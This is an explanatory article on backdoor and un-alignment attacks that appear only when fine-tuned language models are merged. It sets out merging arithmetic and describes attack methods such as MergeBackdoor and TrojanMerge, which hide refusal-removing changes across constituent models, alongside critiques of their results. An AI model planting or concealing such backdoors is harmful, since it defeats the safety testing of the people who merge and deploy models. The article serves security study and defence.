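# Malicious Behavior That Appears Only After Models Are Merged

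## What does it mean for harm to appear only after a merge?

Model merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned neural networks into one model without further training. (The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what a network does with an input.) People usually download the models they merge from public repositories, where almost anyone can upload one. Since 2025, security researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare models that look safe when each is tested alone but produce an unsafe model when merged. The merged model can misclassify an input, answer a dangerous request, or leak a named person's private details.

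In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pairs of language models from three families and sent each model a standard set of dangerous requests. Alone, the altered models gave harmful answers to between 3.1% and 29.0% of the requests. After merging, the rate rose to between 71.9% and 85.4%. Merges of the same models without the alterations stayed between 1.9% and 24.0%, so merging by itself does not account for the increase.

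### What a merge does to the weights

Merging begins with fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a general-purpose base model, such as one of Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen models, and trains it further on examples from one field, such as medicine or mathematics. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture and number of weights as the base, but many of the weights have shifted a little. Subtracting each base weight from the corresponding fine-tuned weight gives a list of these shifts. Researchers call this list the task vector, on the view that it holds what the model learned in fine-tuning.

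Write W₀ for the weights of the base model and Wᵢ for the weights of fine-tuned model number i. Its task vector is then

τᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

and a merge of n fine-tuned models has the weights

W = W₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each λ is a merging coefficient, which sets the weight of one task vector in the sum. The models being combined are the constituent models (also called source, upstream or specialized models), and the result is the merged model.

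In the formula, whatever a supplier has put into a task vector goes straight into the final weights, which makes merging a security question. But an attack is difficult because, as Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *RogueMerge*, the person doing the merge sets the coefficients, and the supplier does not know how much a contribution will count or what else will be in the sum.

All this assumes that the merged models share a base model. Two networks trained from different starting points can store the same skill in different weights, so adding their weights position by position mixes unrelated ones unless someone first matches the corresponding neurons. Ordinary merging avoids this problem by combining only fine-tunes of one base model, and the attacks target the same kind of merge.

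The common merging methods are variations on the formula. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, sort them into methods that only choose the coefficients, such as averaging and Task Arithmetic, and methods that first change the task vectors, such as TIES and DARE. To compare these four methods on a single weight, suppose that three constituents have shifted it by +0.8, +0.6 and −0.5.

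Simple averaging gives every task vector the coefficient 1/n, which is the same as averaging the models' weights directly. The example weight moves by +0.3. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of attacks on merging, reports that averaging works better when the merged models come from the same domain.

In Task Arithmetic, the person merging the models can choose any coefficients, either one for all task vectors or a different one for each. The example weight moves by +0.9 if every coefficient is 1, and by +0.27 if every coefficient is 0.3, which the BadMerging study gives as the usual setting for image models. A negative coefficient subtracts a skill instead of adding it.

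TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) first resets all but the largest shifts in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then picks the dominant direction, up or down, and averages only the shifts that agree with it. If all three shifts in the example are large enough to survive trimming, the dominant direction is up, so TIES drops the −0.5 and moves the weight by +0.7 before any overall scaling.

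DARE, short for "drop and rescale", deletes a random share of the shifts in each task vector and enlarges the rest to keep the expected total the same. If it drops half of them, it doubles the others, so the +0.8 becomes either 0 or +1.6 with equal odds. The merger then adds the resulting task vectors as usual.

TIES and DARE are designed to stop constituent models from interfering with each other, not to provide security. But both discard parts of every task vector, so an attacker who hides something in one must allow for losing some of it.

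A constituent can be an adapter instead of a whole model. An adapter is a small file that a user downloads separately and adds to the base model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, produces one by training a few small matrices for selected layers while leaving the base model unchanged, as *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes. For Llama-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues put the size of a LoRA update at about 60 million numbers, less than 1% of the model. For merging, an adapter is a task vector in compact form, and the formula applies to it unchanged.

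### Who merges models, and how often

Merging is attractive because it needs no training run and no training data. According to *Model Merging* (2026), combining separately fine-tuned versions of one base model is by far the most popular kind of merging in the open-source community, because people can make new models from public fine-tunes without seeing the data behind them. For example, merging a coding model with a Japanese-language model can produce one that codes in Japanese. Merging also appeals to companies, which may have dozens of fine-tuned versions of a model left over from past projects, because one merged model is cheaper to store and run than several. Zhang and colleagues list Google, Microsoft and IBM among the companies that had proposed merging methods by 2024.

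How much people gain by merging models is less clear. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four Llama and Qwen models, combining varying numbers of twelve public fine-tunes of each. Only Task Arithmetic reliably beat the base model across sixteen standard benchmarks, and the improvement was generally below 1%. This is evidence against merging randomly chosen fine-tunes to get a better all-round model. But the benchmarks measured general ability, so the results reveal little about whether merging can combine specific skills, such as Japanese and coding. Earlier work had found that merged models keep much of their constituents' ability in their own fields.

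Merging is also a minority practice on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models there and found merges "considerably more rare" than the other kinds of derived model, which are fine-tunes, adapters and quantized copies (which store the weights at lower precision to save memory). Chen and colleagues give a current count for one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has over 160 merged derivatives. People who merge models have far more to choose from. Hugging Face's 2026 report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of all kinds for Qwen models, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones each day in the first seven months of the year.

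Dividing the first number by the second would not give a share, because one covers a single model and the other a whole family. Both also omit unpublished merges, such as those a company makes from downloaded models for its own use, and Laufer and colleagues could count a relationship only where the uploader had recorded it. Public merges seem to be few compared with fine-tunes, but these gaps make the overall exposure hard to estimate.

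### Backdoors, triggers and refusals

Much of the vocabulary for these attacks comes from older work on backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model, usually through the training data or the training procedure, and a trigger is the input pattern that sets it off. In the standard example from image classification, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier reads ordinary pictures correctly but reports a stop sign if a picture contains a certain small patch, even when the picture shows a speed limit. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) explains that such models are hard to catch because they behave as expected on clean inputs, and a tester who does not know the trigger can test only clean inputs.

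In chat models, the attacker usually wants something other than a wrong label. Some attacks target safety alignment, the training that makes a model refuse requests for dangerous help, and aim to stop the refusals. Chen and colleagues use the term "backdoor unalignment" for an attack that makes the model comply with dangerous requests when the prompt contains a trigger and refuse them otherwise.

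Researchers measure all of these attacks with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Papers define success differently. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts the triggered inputs for which the model gives a fixed output chosen by the attacker. The harmful score of Li and colleagues is the share of dangerous requests to which the model gives a harmful answer, so it is an ASR for attacks on alignment.

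An ASR means little without the same figure for a merge that nobody has attacked. In RogueMerge's experiments on prompt injection, where instructions slipped into the input override the user's, clean merged models already followed the injected instructions 29.5% of the time, on average across four merging methods. The attack raised this to 48.3%, an increase of 18.8 percentage points. In the paper's backdoor experiments, the attack raised the rate from 0% to 100%. Without the clean figures, a reader would think the prompt-injection attack was about half as strong as the backdoor attack.

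### The two tests

An attack is merge-conditioned if the harmful behavior is absent from every constituent model when it is run alone but present in the merged model. If the attack uses a trigger, the behavior must be absent from the constituents even when the input contains that trigger. A constituent that behaves well only because the tester does not know the trigger has an ordinary backdoor. This literature treats merging, a routine operation by the user, as the step that activates the dormant behavior.

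The table sets out what an ideal attack of each kind would look like.

| Kind of attack | Constituent, no trigger | Constituent, trigger present | Merged model, no trigger | Merged model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge-surviving backdoor | normal | harmful | normal | harmful |
| Merge-conditioned, with trigger | normal | normal | normal | harmful |
| Merge-conditioned, without trigger | normal | no trigger exists | harmful | no trigger exists |

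Real experiments fit the table less neatly, especially in the columns for constituents, where "absent" is a matter of degree. One of the Llama 2 models that Li and colleagues altered had a harmful score of 26.3% alone, against 3.1% for the original. On a strict reading it fails the first test, although the merged model scored much higher, at 71.9%. Applying the first test fairly therefore requires comparing the altered constituent with the unaltered one. The second test similarly requires a comparison with a clean merge, because merging can weaken a model's refusals by accident, without any attack.

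The first row of the table describes the older kind of attack, the merge-surviving backdoor, which is already active in one constituent. The merge is an obstacle to the attacker because a small coefficient shrinks whatever the attacker has planted. In their BadMerging study of image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues found that existing backdoors, effective in the original model, had an ASR below 20% after merging, while the backdoor they designed to withstand changes in the coefficients stayed above 90%. A year later, Yuan and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their altered Llama-3-8B gave the attacker's output on every triggered input before the merge, and the merged models did so on 91.8% to 100% of them, depending on the merging method and the task. A conventional backdoor tried for comparison also worked every time before the merge, but never after it. RogueMerge goes further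 by requiring a single malicious task vector to work among partners and settings unknown to the attacker, for four different threats, and Zhang and colleagues report results from more than 170 merged models. But its training objective rewards only success after merging and competence at the advertised task, with no term to keep the uploaded model harmless by itself. Like the other two attacks, it is built to pass the second test but not the first.

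A merge-surviving backdoor can be found in the uploaded model, though this may be hard, and a tester who guessed the trigger would see the malicious behavior. With an ideal merge-conditioned attack, even a tester who knew the trigger would see nothing wrong until the merge.

### How many models the attacker supplies, and whether there is a trigger

Merge-conditioned attacks differ in how much of the merge the attacker must control. In a multi-sided attack, the attacker supplies all the constituents needed to produce the harm. In a one-sided attack, one malicious constituent is enough, and honest people supply the others. MergeBackdoor (Lijin Wang and colleagues, 2025) and TrojanMerge (Li and colleagues) are multi-sided, while SMOKE (Chen and colleagues) is one-sided.

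Chen and colleagues consider the multi-sided assumption less realistic, and they would surely be right if victims picked models at random. If a victim had a one in a hundred chance of choosing any given upload, independently of the others, the chance of choosing both halves of a malicious pair would be one in ten thousand. But nobody picks models that way, and an attacker could make both more likely to be chosen by publishing them under different names, each the best available in its field, or by posting a recipe that recommends merging them. Li and colleagues describe merges of two models as the dominant practice, so an attacker may often need to place only a pair. The multi-sided attack still depends more on the victim's choices, since replacing one malicious model with an honest one removes part of what the attacker prepared.

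The other difference is whether the merged model needs a trigger. TrojanMerge needs none, so its merged model answers dangerous requests from anyone. MergeBackdoor and SMOKE both rely on one. Li and colleagues count the lack of a trigger as an advantage for the attacker, because a trigger leaves a recognizable mark in the input that many defenses look for. That seems right for those defenses, but anyone who sends the merged model an ordinary set of dangerous requests will see the failure at once. Zhang and colleagues concede the same weakness in the untriggered versions of RogueMerge, where a defender who tests with attack prompts measures the same success rate that the attacker gets. They suggest adding a trigger so that the defender's test inputs no longer match the attacker's. Someone who merges models and tests the result therefore has a good chance of noticing an attack without a trigger,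 but a much lower chance if the harm depends on a trigger that the tests don't include.

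## How can models that are each harmless combine into a harmful one?

Every possible setting of a model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. The points whose models pass a given safety test make up the safe region. Averaging two models gives a point on the straight line between them, halfway along if they count equally and nearer to the one that counts more if they don't.

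Attacks that appear only after models are averaged are possible because the safe region is not convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A crescent, for example, is not convex, because the line between its two tips passes outside it. If the safe region were convex, every average of safe models would be safe, however many models went in and whatever share each one had, so nobody could build such an attack.

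Harmless models can combine into a harmful one because averaging two models' weights does not average their behavior. A network's layers multiply one set of weights by results that depend on another set. For example, if a network has only two weights and outputs their product, the models (2, 0) and (0, 2) both output 0, but their average, (1, 1), outputs 1.

Even if the region of harmless models were convex, only averages of harmless models would be sure to stay inside it, and many merges are not averages. In Task Arithmetic, the coefficients can add up to more than 1, which can put the merged model outside the region. If they add up to less than 1, the merge is still an average, but the base model makes up the remaining share. The merged model may then be harmful if the base is a raw pretrained model that nobody has trained to refuse anything.

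Nothing in the arithmetic of merging prevents a merged model from being less safe than both of the models it combines, which is easy to overlook. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that a merge between a base model and its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Its measurements agree with this for two models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell and then leveled off at about the base model's own. But results from two models can't show that this safety is inherent to such merges.

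At least four routes lead from safe constituents to a harmful merged model:

- Small harmful parts add up past a threshold.
- Two models hide the same harmful change behind masks that cancel in the merge.
- One model sits so close to the edge of the safe region that an ordinary merge pushes it out.
- One model supplies dangerous knowledge and another the willingness to share it.

In all of these cases, the harm comes from combining the models. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) uses the term "composition-specific" for a loss of safety that appears when individually benign adapters are combined.

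The numerical examples below show that each route is arithmetically possible, but they are not evidence about real models, whose safety depends on more than one or two numbers.

### Parts that add up

Suppose a model's harmfulness is a score that is linear in its weights, the base model scores 0, and harm appears above 1. Two fine-tuned models each score 0.6, so both are safe. Adding both task vectors to the base model with coefficients of 1 gives a score of 1.2, which is harmful. Averaging the two models gives 0.6, the same as either model alone.

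With a linear score, averaging harmless models cannot cross the threshold, because the safe region has a single flat edge and is therefore convex. Only adding them can, and the danger grows with the number of models. At a coefficient of 0.3, five such models would total only 0.9, but a sixth would bring the total to 1.08, past the threshold. Someone who had safely merged the first five might reasonably blame the sixth, although it is no different from the others.

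The closest measurements come from image classifiers. *Backdoor Vectors* isolates a backdoor by subtracting the weights of a clean model from those of a backdoored model for the same task. The researchers added this difference to a clean model in increasing amounts. The attack success rate climbed steeply while accuracy on ordinary images held up, which is roughly what a threshold would produce. Adding a second backdoor also strengthened the first. The effect was strong when the two differed only in random seed or the position of the trigger patch, and weaker when they targeted different labels or came from different tasks.

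But the components combined in this study were already backdoors. The results support the idea that harmful shifts accumulate, and do not show whether an attacker could split such a shift into pieces that are each harmless.

### Masks that cancel

Averaging harmless models can also produce a harmful one when weights of opposite sign cancel. For example, a model might have two weights that matter: a payload *a*, which produces the harm, and a mask *b*, which suppresses it. The model's score is *a* − |*b*|, and the model is harmful if the score exceeds 0.5. The mask works equally well whether it is positive or negative, because only its size affects the score.

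An attacker publishes two models, (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first number is the payload and the second is the mask. Each contains the full payload and a full mask, so each scores 0. Averaging the models gives (1, 0). The payload is the same in both, so it remains, while the opposite masks cancel out.

| Models in the merge, equally weighted | Payload | Mask | Score | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
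| First malicious model alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| Second malicious model alone | 1 | −1 | 0 | no |
| Both malicious models | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| First malicious model and a clean one (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | no |
| Second malicious model and a clean one | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no |
| Both malicious models and one clean one | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | yes |
| Both malicious models and two clean ones | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no, exactly at the threshold |

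Merging either malicious model with a clean one cannot activate it, because averaging shrinks the payload and the mask together. The attacker therefore has to supply both models.

The two models must also count for roughly the same amount. If an average gives one of them the weight *x* and the other 1 − *x*, the payload stays at 1 but the mask becomes 2*x* − 1. Harm then appears only for *x* between 0.25 and 0.75. More generally, with positive coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ the score is

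λ₁ + λ₂ − |λ₁ − λ₂|

which equals twice the smaller coefficient. The larger one makes no difference. Whatever the merging method does with the rest of the sum, the smaller coefficient has to exceed 0.25.

Real attacks have roughly the same structure. In TrojanMerge, Li and colleagues require the changes hidden in the individual models to average out to one precomputed change that removes safety behavior. Whatever each model's change contains beyond this shared payload must therefore sum to zero across the set. These remainders cancel in the same way as masks, though the paper does not call them that, and the attack also weakens when one model dominates the merge.

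The example is a poor guide to how TIES would behave in a real network, however. In the example, TIES would drop one of the two masks because it keeps only the shifts in the dominant direction. The other mask would still cover the payload, and the merged model would be safe. In a real network, the masking is spread over many weights, so TIES might keep parts of each mask, and there is no reason to expect the mixture to cover the payload as either mask did.

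### A model near the edge

An attacker who can place only one model might try to leave it barely safe, so that almost any change makes it harmful. In the linear score example, where the threshold is 1, the attacker's model scores 0.95 and an honest partner scores 0.1 because fine-tuning has slightly loosened its refusals. Adding both task vectors gives 1.05, which crosses the threshold even though neither the honest model's maker nor the person merging did anything unusual.

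Averaging the same two models gives 0.525, well inside the safe region, so being close to the edge is not enough for averaging to cause harm. The edge must also curve inward, as on the inner side of a crescent, where a short step toward another point of the crescent can leave the crescent.

An attacker who does not know the partner model cannot predict which direction merging will move the weights. A model might be close to the boundary of harmful behavior in one direction and far from it in another. A model can also be near that boundary without any attacker, because its developer did not train it to refuse firmly. Such models are common and account for much of the accidental damage from merging.

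### Knowledge and willingness

In the two-weight network from the start of this section, suppose the first weight represents dangerous knowledge and the second represents willingness to explain it. Harm requires both, so it depends on their product. The product is 0 for the model (2, 0), which has the knowledge but refuses to explain it, and for the model (0, 2), which would explain anything but lacks the knowledge. Their average, (1, 1), has some of each, so its product is 1.

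As a deliberate attack, this seems harder to hide than cancellation. Refusal tests usually measure whether a model complies with dangerous requests. A model that complies but lacks the knowledge to answer correctly would fail many of these tests, unless the grader counted compliance as a failure only when the answer was accurate.

A harmful merge may not need two specialists, because much of the knowledge is already in the base model that all the constituents share. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* varied the base model's share of the merge and found that scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed (Qwen stayed between 60% and 62%), even as safety scores on toxic text fell. Merging had weakened the models' restraint without reducing their knowledge. A constituent that contributes only a willingness to comply with harmful requests could therefore be enough, and people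 deliberately merge in "uncensored" models whose makers have removed the refusals.

### How often does merging lose safety by accident?

On this question, most later papers cite *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* by Hammoud and colleagues (2024). The study found that popular merging methods can pass a poorly aligned constituent's behavior on to the merged model. Every set of models in its results included a poorly aligned one, so it leaves open what happens when all the constituents are well aligned. *AlignMerge* (2025) misdescribes the result as a loss of safety "even when each component model is individually safe".

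Newer measurements of that case are mostly reassuring for plain requests. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) started from six chat models that already refused dangerous requests. They fine-tuned each model separately on five ordinary datasets for general instructions, coding and mathematics, then merged the results in pairs, giving ten merges per chat model. The average rate of harmful compliance was 0.0 for both sizes of Llama 2 and at most 0.04 for the other four models. The paper gives no unit beside these figures but defines the rate as a fraction, so 0.04 would mean 4%.

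Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, found more mixed results. They built 120 merges by adding either a mathematics fine-tune or an uncensored one to three instruction-tuned models, using four methods and five coefficients. They also tried a few other fine-tunes, including one on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They counted an answer as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. The table shows some of these results beside those from the unattacked merges that Li and colleagues made for comparison.

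| Study | What went into the merge | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | two Llama 2 chat models | 3.1% and 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Li and colleagues | two Llama 3 chat models | 1.0% and 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Li and colleagues | two Mistral chat models | 25.0% and 21.9% | 24.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and mathematics | 20% | down to 9% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and Alpaca | 20% | 28% |
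| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5 and an uncensored model | 20% | up to 61% |
| Ma and colleagues | Mistral and either mathematics or an uncensored model | 48% | 51% to 65% |

The apparent gain in safety from mathematics is mostly not real. Ma and colleagues traced it largely to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The more cautious conclusion is that mathematics did not make Qwen less safe, nor Llama 3.1, which behaved similarly.

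Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in which models were merged. Merging in an uncensored model raised the rate of harmful answers for every model, as Hammoud and colleagues would have predicted. Merging in a model with an ordinary skill made little difference to a model that refused firmly, but even a mathematics model made Mistral worse. Mistral gave harmful answers to almost half of the requests before any merging, so it is a natural example of a model that a small change could make less safe. The choice of merging method hardly mattered, since the results of the four methods were within 3.5 percentage points of each other.

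The tests also differ. Zhe and colleagues used blunt requests that their models almost always refused before merging, so a small loss of safety would be hard to detect. Four of their ten merges for each chat model included an Alpaca fine-tune, and the averages stayed near zero. On the requests Ma and colleagues used, unmerged Qwen2.5 already failed a fifth of the time, and an Alpaca fine-tune added eight points. Ordinary fine-tuning might cause a mild loss in both cases, with only the second test sensitive enough to detect it. This is a guess, because the models also differ.

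Merging in a model that rarely refuses harmful requests does not always make the result unsafe. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of a small Gemma model in equal shares. One had learned to refuse manipulative requests, and the other to grade medical prompts by how harmful they were. The grader by itself refused fewer than 1% of the manipulative requests, but the merged models refused between 81% and 85%. However, grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%, which is worse than guessing among the four grades.

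The researchers attribute this mainly to the size of the task vectors. The two vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, but the refusal vector was four to five times larger in every layer, so it dominated even when the models were merged with equal weights. When the researchers retrained the refusing model on far less data, the gap narrowed and one method, a combination of DARE and TIES, reversed the outcome. Refusals dropped to 29%, about the level of the original Gemma model, and grading recovered to 20%. The other three methods still lost the grading, so size cannot be the whole explanation. But the results suggest that a badly aligned constituent does most damage when its task vector is large compared with the others. They also show that a merge can destroy one safety skill without a refusal test detecting the loss.

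Merging can even restore lost safety. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning and recovered some of the safety lost in fine-tuning. In the geometric picture, averaging moved the model partway back from the edge it had drifted toward.

Comparing a task vector with directions known to remove refusals does not reliably show whether it leads out of the safe region, evidently because other directions also lead out. Ma and colleagues made this comparison using the directions in which a public model with its refusals edited out differs from the original. The uncensored model in their main experiments lay almost entirely along these directions, with an overlap of 99%, while the mathematics model had an overlap of about 0.1%. But a second uncensored model, whose makers had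 removed the refusals by further training, also overlapped by only 0.1%, and merging it into Qwen raised harmful answers from 20% to 47%.

Zhe, Li, Ma and their colleagues measured these merges' rates of harmful answers using plainly worded requests. Merged models can do much worse under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, but merging is not necessarily to blame. A merge of Gemma-2-9B with a mathematics model gave harmful answers to 2% of plain requests and 60% of requests wrapped in known jailbreak templates. The unmerged Gemma model gave harmful answers to 64% of requests in the same templates.

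None of these studies tested a representative sample of published merges, so nobody knows what share of them have lost safety by accident. The rates still help in judging a suspicious result. If two firmly aligned Llama models merge into one that answers 70% of dangerous requests, an accident is an unlikely explanation. But a rate of 50% or 60% can occur without an attacker if one of the constituents is an uncensored model.

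## How do attackers who supply every model hide the harm until the merge?

An attacker who supplies every model in a merge knows all the weights that will be combined, so they can test the merge in advance and adjust the models until each behaves well alone but the merged model misbehaves. The attacker is uncertain only about the merging method and its settings.

The MergeBackdoor attack trains the constituent models and a simulated merge at the same time, to find weights that hide the harm until the real merge. The TrojanMerge attack splits a weight change that weakens refusals among the constituents, in portions meant to do little harm alone.

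### MergeBackdoor trains the merge along with its parts

Earlier research on the security of merging had mostly shown that one bad model can compromise the merged model, so the obvious precaution was to check each model first. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, asked whether models that pass such a check could still be harmful once merged. Their attack aims to make a merged classifier give a chosen label to any input that contains a trigger, while each of the original models ignores the trigger.

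Training pursues two objectives:

- Each constituent gives the correct label to every input, with or without the trigger.
- A merge of the current constituents gives the correct label to clean inputs and the attacker's label to triggered ones.

In simplified form, training reduces the total

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ + Eₘ

where E₁ to Eₙ are the constituents' errors on their own objective and Eₘ is the merged model's error on the other.

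The researchers call the simulated merge a shadow merge. Its weights are calculated from those of the constituents, so attackers can reduce its error only by changing the constituents. Training therefore computes two gradients for each constituent. (A gradient lists how the error would respond to a small change in each weight.) One gradient comes from the constituent's own error, and the other comes from the merged model's error, traced back through the merging formula. After each batch of examples, the procedure uses both gradients to update the constituents, then recalculates the merge. It uses them together because training for one objective and then the other could undo the first.

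If the simulated merge is a plain average, training on the merged model's error moves every constituent's weights in the same direction, because each constituent contributes equally to every merged weight. Training the constituents to ignore the trigger can move them in different directions, because each update depends on that constituent's own weights. The attack needs this difference because identical constituents would average to the same model, and one model cannot both obey and ignore a trigger. The constituents have to move apart until their average obeys the trigger even though each one ignores it.

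Wang and colleagues tested this on four models: the image classifier ViT; BERT, an older language model often used to classify text; and two newer language models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used six image datasets and six text datasets, and merged the models by averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE. For ViT and BERT, they paired models trained for different tasks, such as classifying everyday objects and handwritten digits for ViT, and film reviews and news topics for BERT.

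Wang and colleagues report that merging raised the attack success rate from the level of random guessing to nearly 100%. Accuracy on clean inputs was comparable to that of normally trained models both before and after the merge, so checking for a drop in accuracy would not reveal the attack.

The rate for "random guessing" depends on the dataset. If the trigger has no effect, the attacker's label still comes up by chance about 10% of the time with ten equally common classes and about 50% of the time with two. A constituent model that gives the attacker's label to half of the triggered film reviews may therefore have no working backdoor. On a two-class dataset, even a rate of "nearly 100%" after merging is a rise of at most about 50 percentage points.

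The attack does not depend on one exact set of merge settings. Wang and colleagues varied the overall scaling, the relative weight of the two models, and how much TIES and DARE discard. They found that at settings where the merged model kept its normal accuracy, the attack success rate could also stay high. Someone who picks settings by testing accuracy, as most people would, therefore also tends to pick settings at which the backdoor works.

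The backdoor also remained effective when the researchers merged a malicious pair of ViT or BERT models with clean models. The attacker therefore needs to supply only the models that the harm depends on, not every model in the merge.

The language-model experiments are less realistic. Each training run used a single dataset and produced two adapters, so both adapters apparently learn the same task. People sometimes average several fine-tunes for one task to improve accuracy, but they usually merge models to combine different skills. The harm is also narrow. As Chen and colleagues point out, attacks of this generation mainly cause misclassification or a fixed output. Making a language model mislabel a film review when it sees a trigger is less serious than making it answer dangerous requests.

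The computing time would not deter many attackers. Wang and colleagues estimate that on a machine with two graphics processors, the attack takes about five hours for each pair of ViT or BERT classifiers and about a day for each pair of language-model adapters.

Training determines where the backdoor goes, so even its designers had to look for it afterwards. They plotted how the attention blocks in each layer of the constituent models represent inputs, then made partial merges that either included only the layers with the most drastic changes or left out only those layers. In TrojanMerge, the attacker chooses the harmful change before doing anything else, so nobody has to search for it.

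### TrojanMerge divides up a known change

Li and colleagues began with a change to the weights, ΔW, that removes much of a model's tendency to refuse. They derived it with a technique from earlier research on model editing, which compares how the model processes safe and unsafe inputs. Subtracting ΔW from a model and uploading the result would be an ordinary attack, and a test with dangerous requests should find it. TrojanMerge instead subtracts a different change from each constituent. These changes, Δ₁ to Δₙ, must satisfy

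Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ = nΔW

Averaging n models divides the sum by n, which leaves exactly ΔW. The merged model therefore has the same weights as the average of the clean models minus ΔW. This equation guarantees that a plain average will contain the harmful change, whereas MergeBackdoor has to learn from examples what a merge will do.

With two models, every solution has the form

Δ₁ = ΔW + R and Δ₂ = ΔW − R

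where R is a remainder that cancels in the average, like the masks in the earlier example. If R were zero, each model would carry the whole of ΔW and would fail a refusal test. The concealment therefore depends entirely on R, and the attack looks for a good one by minimizing two losses, which are penalties for unwanted properties.

The safety loss applies to the model's internal response to dangerous requests, a long list of numbers that one part of a layer outputs. This list can be treated as a vector, with a direction and a length. The loss favors hidden changes that alter the original response's length but not its direction, on the assumption that the model will keep refusing if the direction stays the same.

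The capability loss is meant to protect the model's other abilities. It pushes the hidden change toward being at right angles to the weights that remain after the attacker subtracts it, which means that multiplying each number in the change by the corresponding remaining weight gives products that add up to zero. When this holds, Pythagoras' theorem implies that the hidden change cannot be larger overall than the original weights.

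Li and colleagues found that both losses were necessary. Without the capability loss, the models lost most of their abilities. Without the safety loss, the attack was no longer hidden, and the result was much like subtracting part of ΔW from each model directly.

However, neither loss guarantees its intended result. Deleting half of the weights in a matrix would satisfy the right-angle condition perfectly, because the remaining weight is zero wherever the hidden change is nonzero, but few models would keep their skills after such a deletion.

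More fundamentally, the safety loss conflicts with the equation. Two fine-tunes of the same base model respond to most requests in nearly the same direction. Suppose each hidden change moderately alters the length of that response but not its direction. Then ΔW, the average of those changes, does the same, so the merged model's response also keeps its direction. If ΔW works by changing the response's direction, at least one constituent's response must change direction too. By the attack's own measure of safety, then, the constituents can hide the harm only imperfectly, and some of it should show in tests.

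MergeBackdoor does not have this conflict, because it penalizes a constituent's wrong answers directly and leaves the internal responses free to change. That may be one reason its constituents look cleaner, though suppressing a wrong label is probably also easier than preserving refusals across hundreds of different requests.

### Do TrojanMerge's constituents look clean?

The experiments used two public models from each of three families. One was a chat model with safety training, and the other was an instruction-tuned model: Tulu 2 for Llama 2, Tulu 3 for Llama 3 and OpenChat 3.5 for Mistral. The researchers shaped the hidden changes with dangerous requests from JailbreakBench and tested the models on 520 requests from a separate collection, AdvBench. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The merges in the table below use Task Arithmetic.

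| Model | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, altered | MMLU, original | MMLU, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat | 3.1% | 26.3% | 46.8% | 39.2% |
| Tulu 2 | 8.1% | 29.0% | 51.7% | 41.5% |
| Merge of the two | 1.9% | 71.9% | 50.8% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3 chat | 1.0% | 23.3% | 65.6% | 57.1% |
| Tulu 3 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 65.0% | 59.7% |
| Merge of the two | 3.1% | 81.0% | 65.2% | 58.2% |
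| Mistral chat | 25.0% | 23.1% | 64.1% | 48.1% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 21.9% | 26.2% | 64.1% | 49.7% |
| Merge of the two | 24.0% | 85.4% | 61.2% | 53.1% |

The harmful change almost certainly becomes active after merging. Altering the constituent models raised the merged model's rate of harmful answers by 61 to 78 percentage points, far more than any accidental increase in the clean merges.

The claim that the constituents look clean is much weaker. Li and colleagues describe the altered models' scores as consistently low and comparable to the originals', citing OpenChat's rise from 21.9% to 26.2%. That is one of the milder cases, and the scores of three of the six constituents rose by more than 20 points. The altered Llama 2 chat model answered about 137 of the 520 requests harmfully, compared with about 16 for the original. Llama 3 chat's score rose from about 1% to almost 25%. Anyone who compared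 these models with the originals would see that something had gone wrong.

The two Mistral models pass that comparison, with rates close to what they were before, but the originals already answered more than a fifth of the requests, so there was less safety to preserve. The altered Mistral models also lost the most ability. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%. The original Mistral chat model scored 39 points above guessing and the altered one 23, a loss of about two fifths of the margin. People who merge models generally want the best they can find, and an attacker would struggle to present such a model as the best available in its field.

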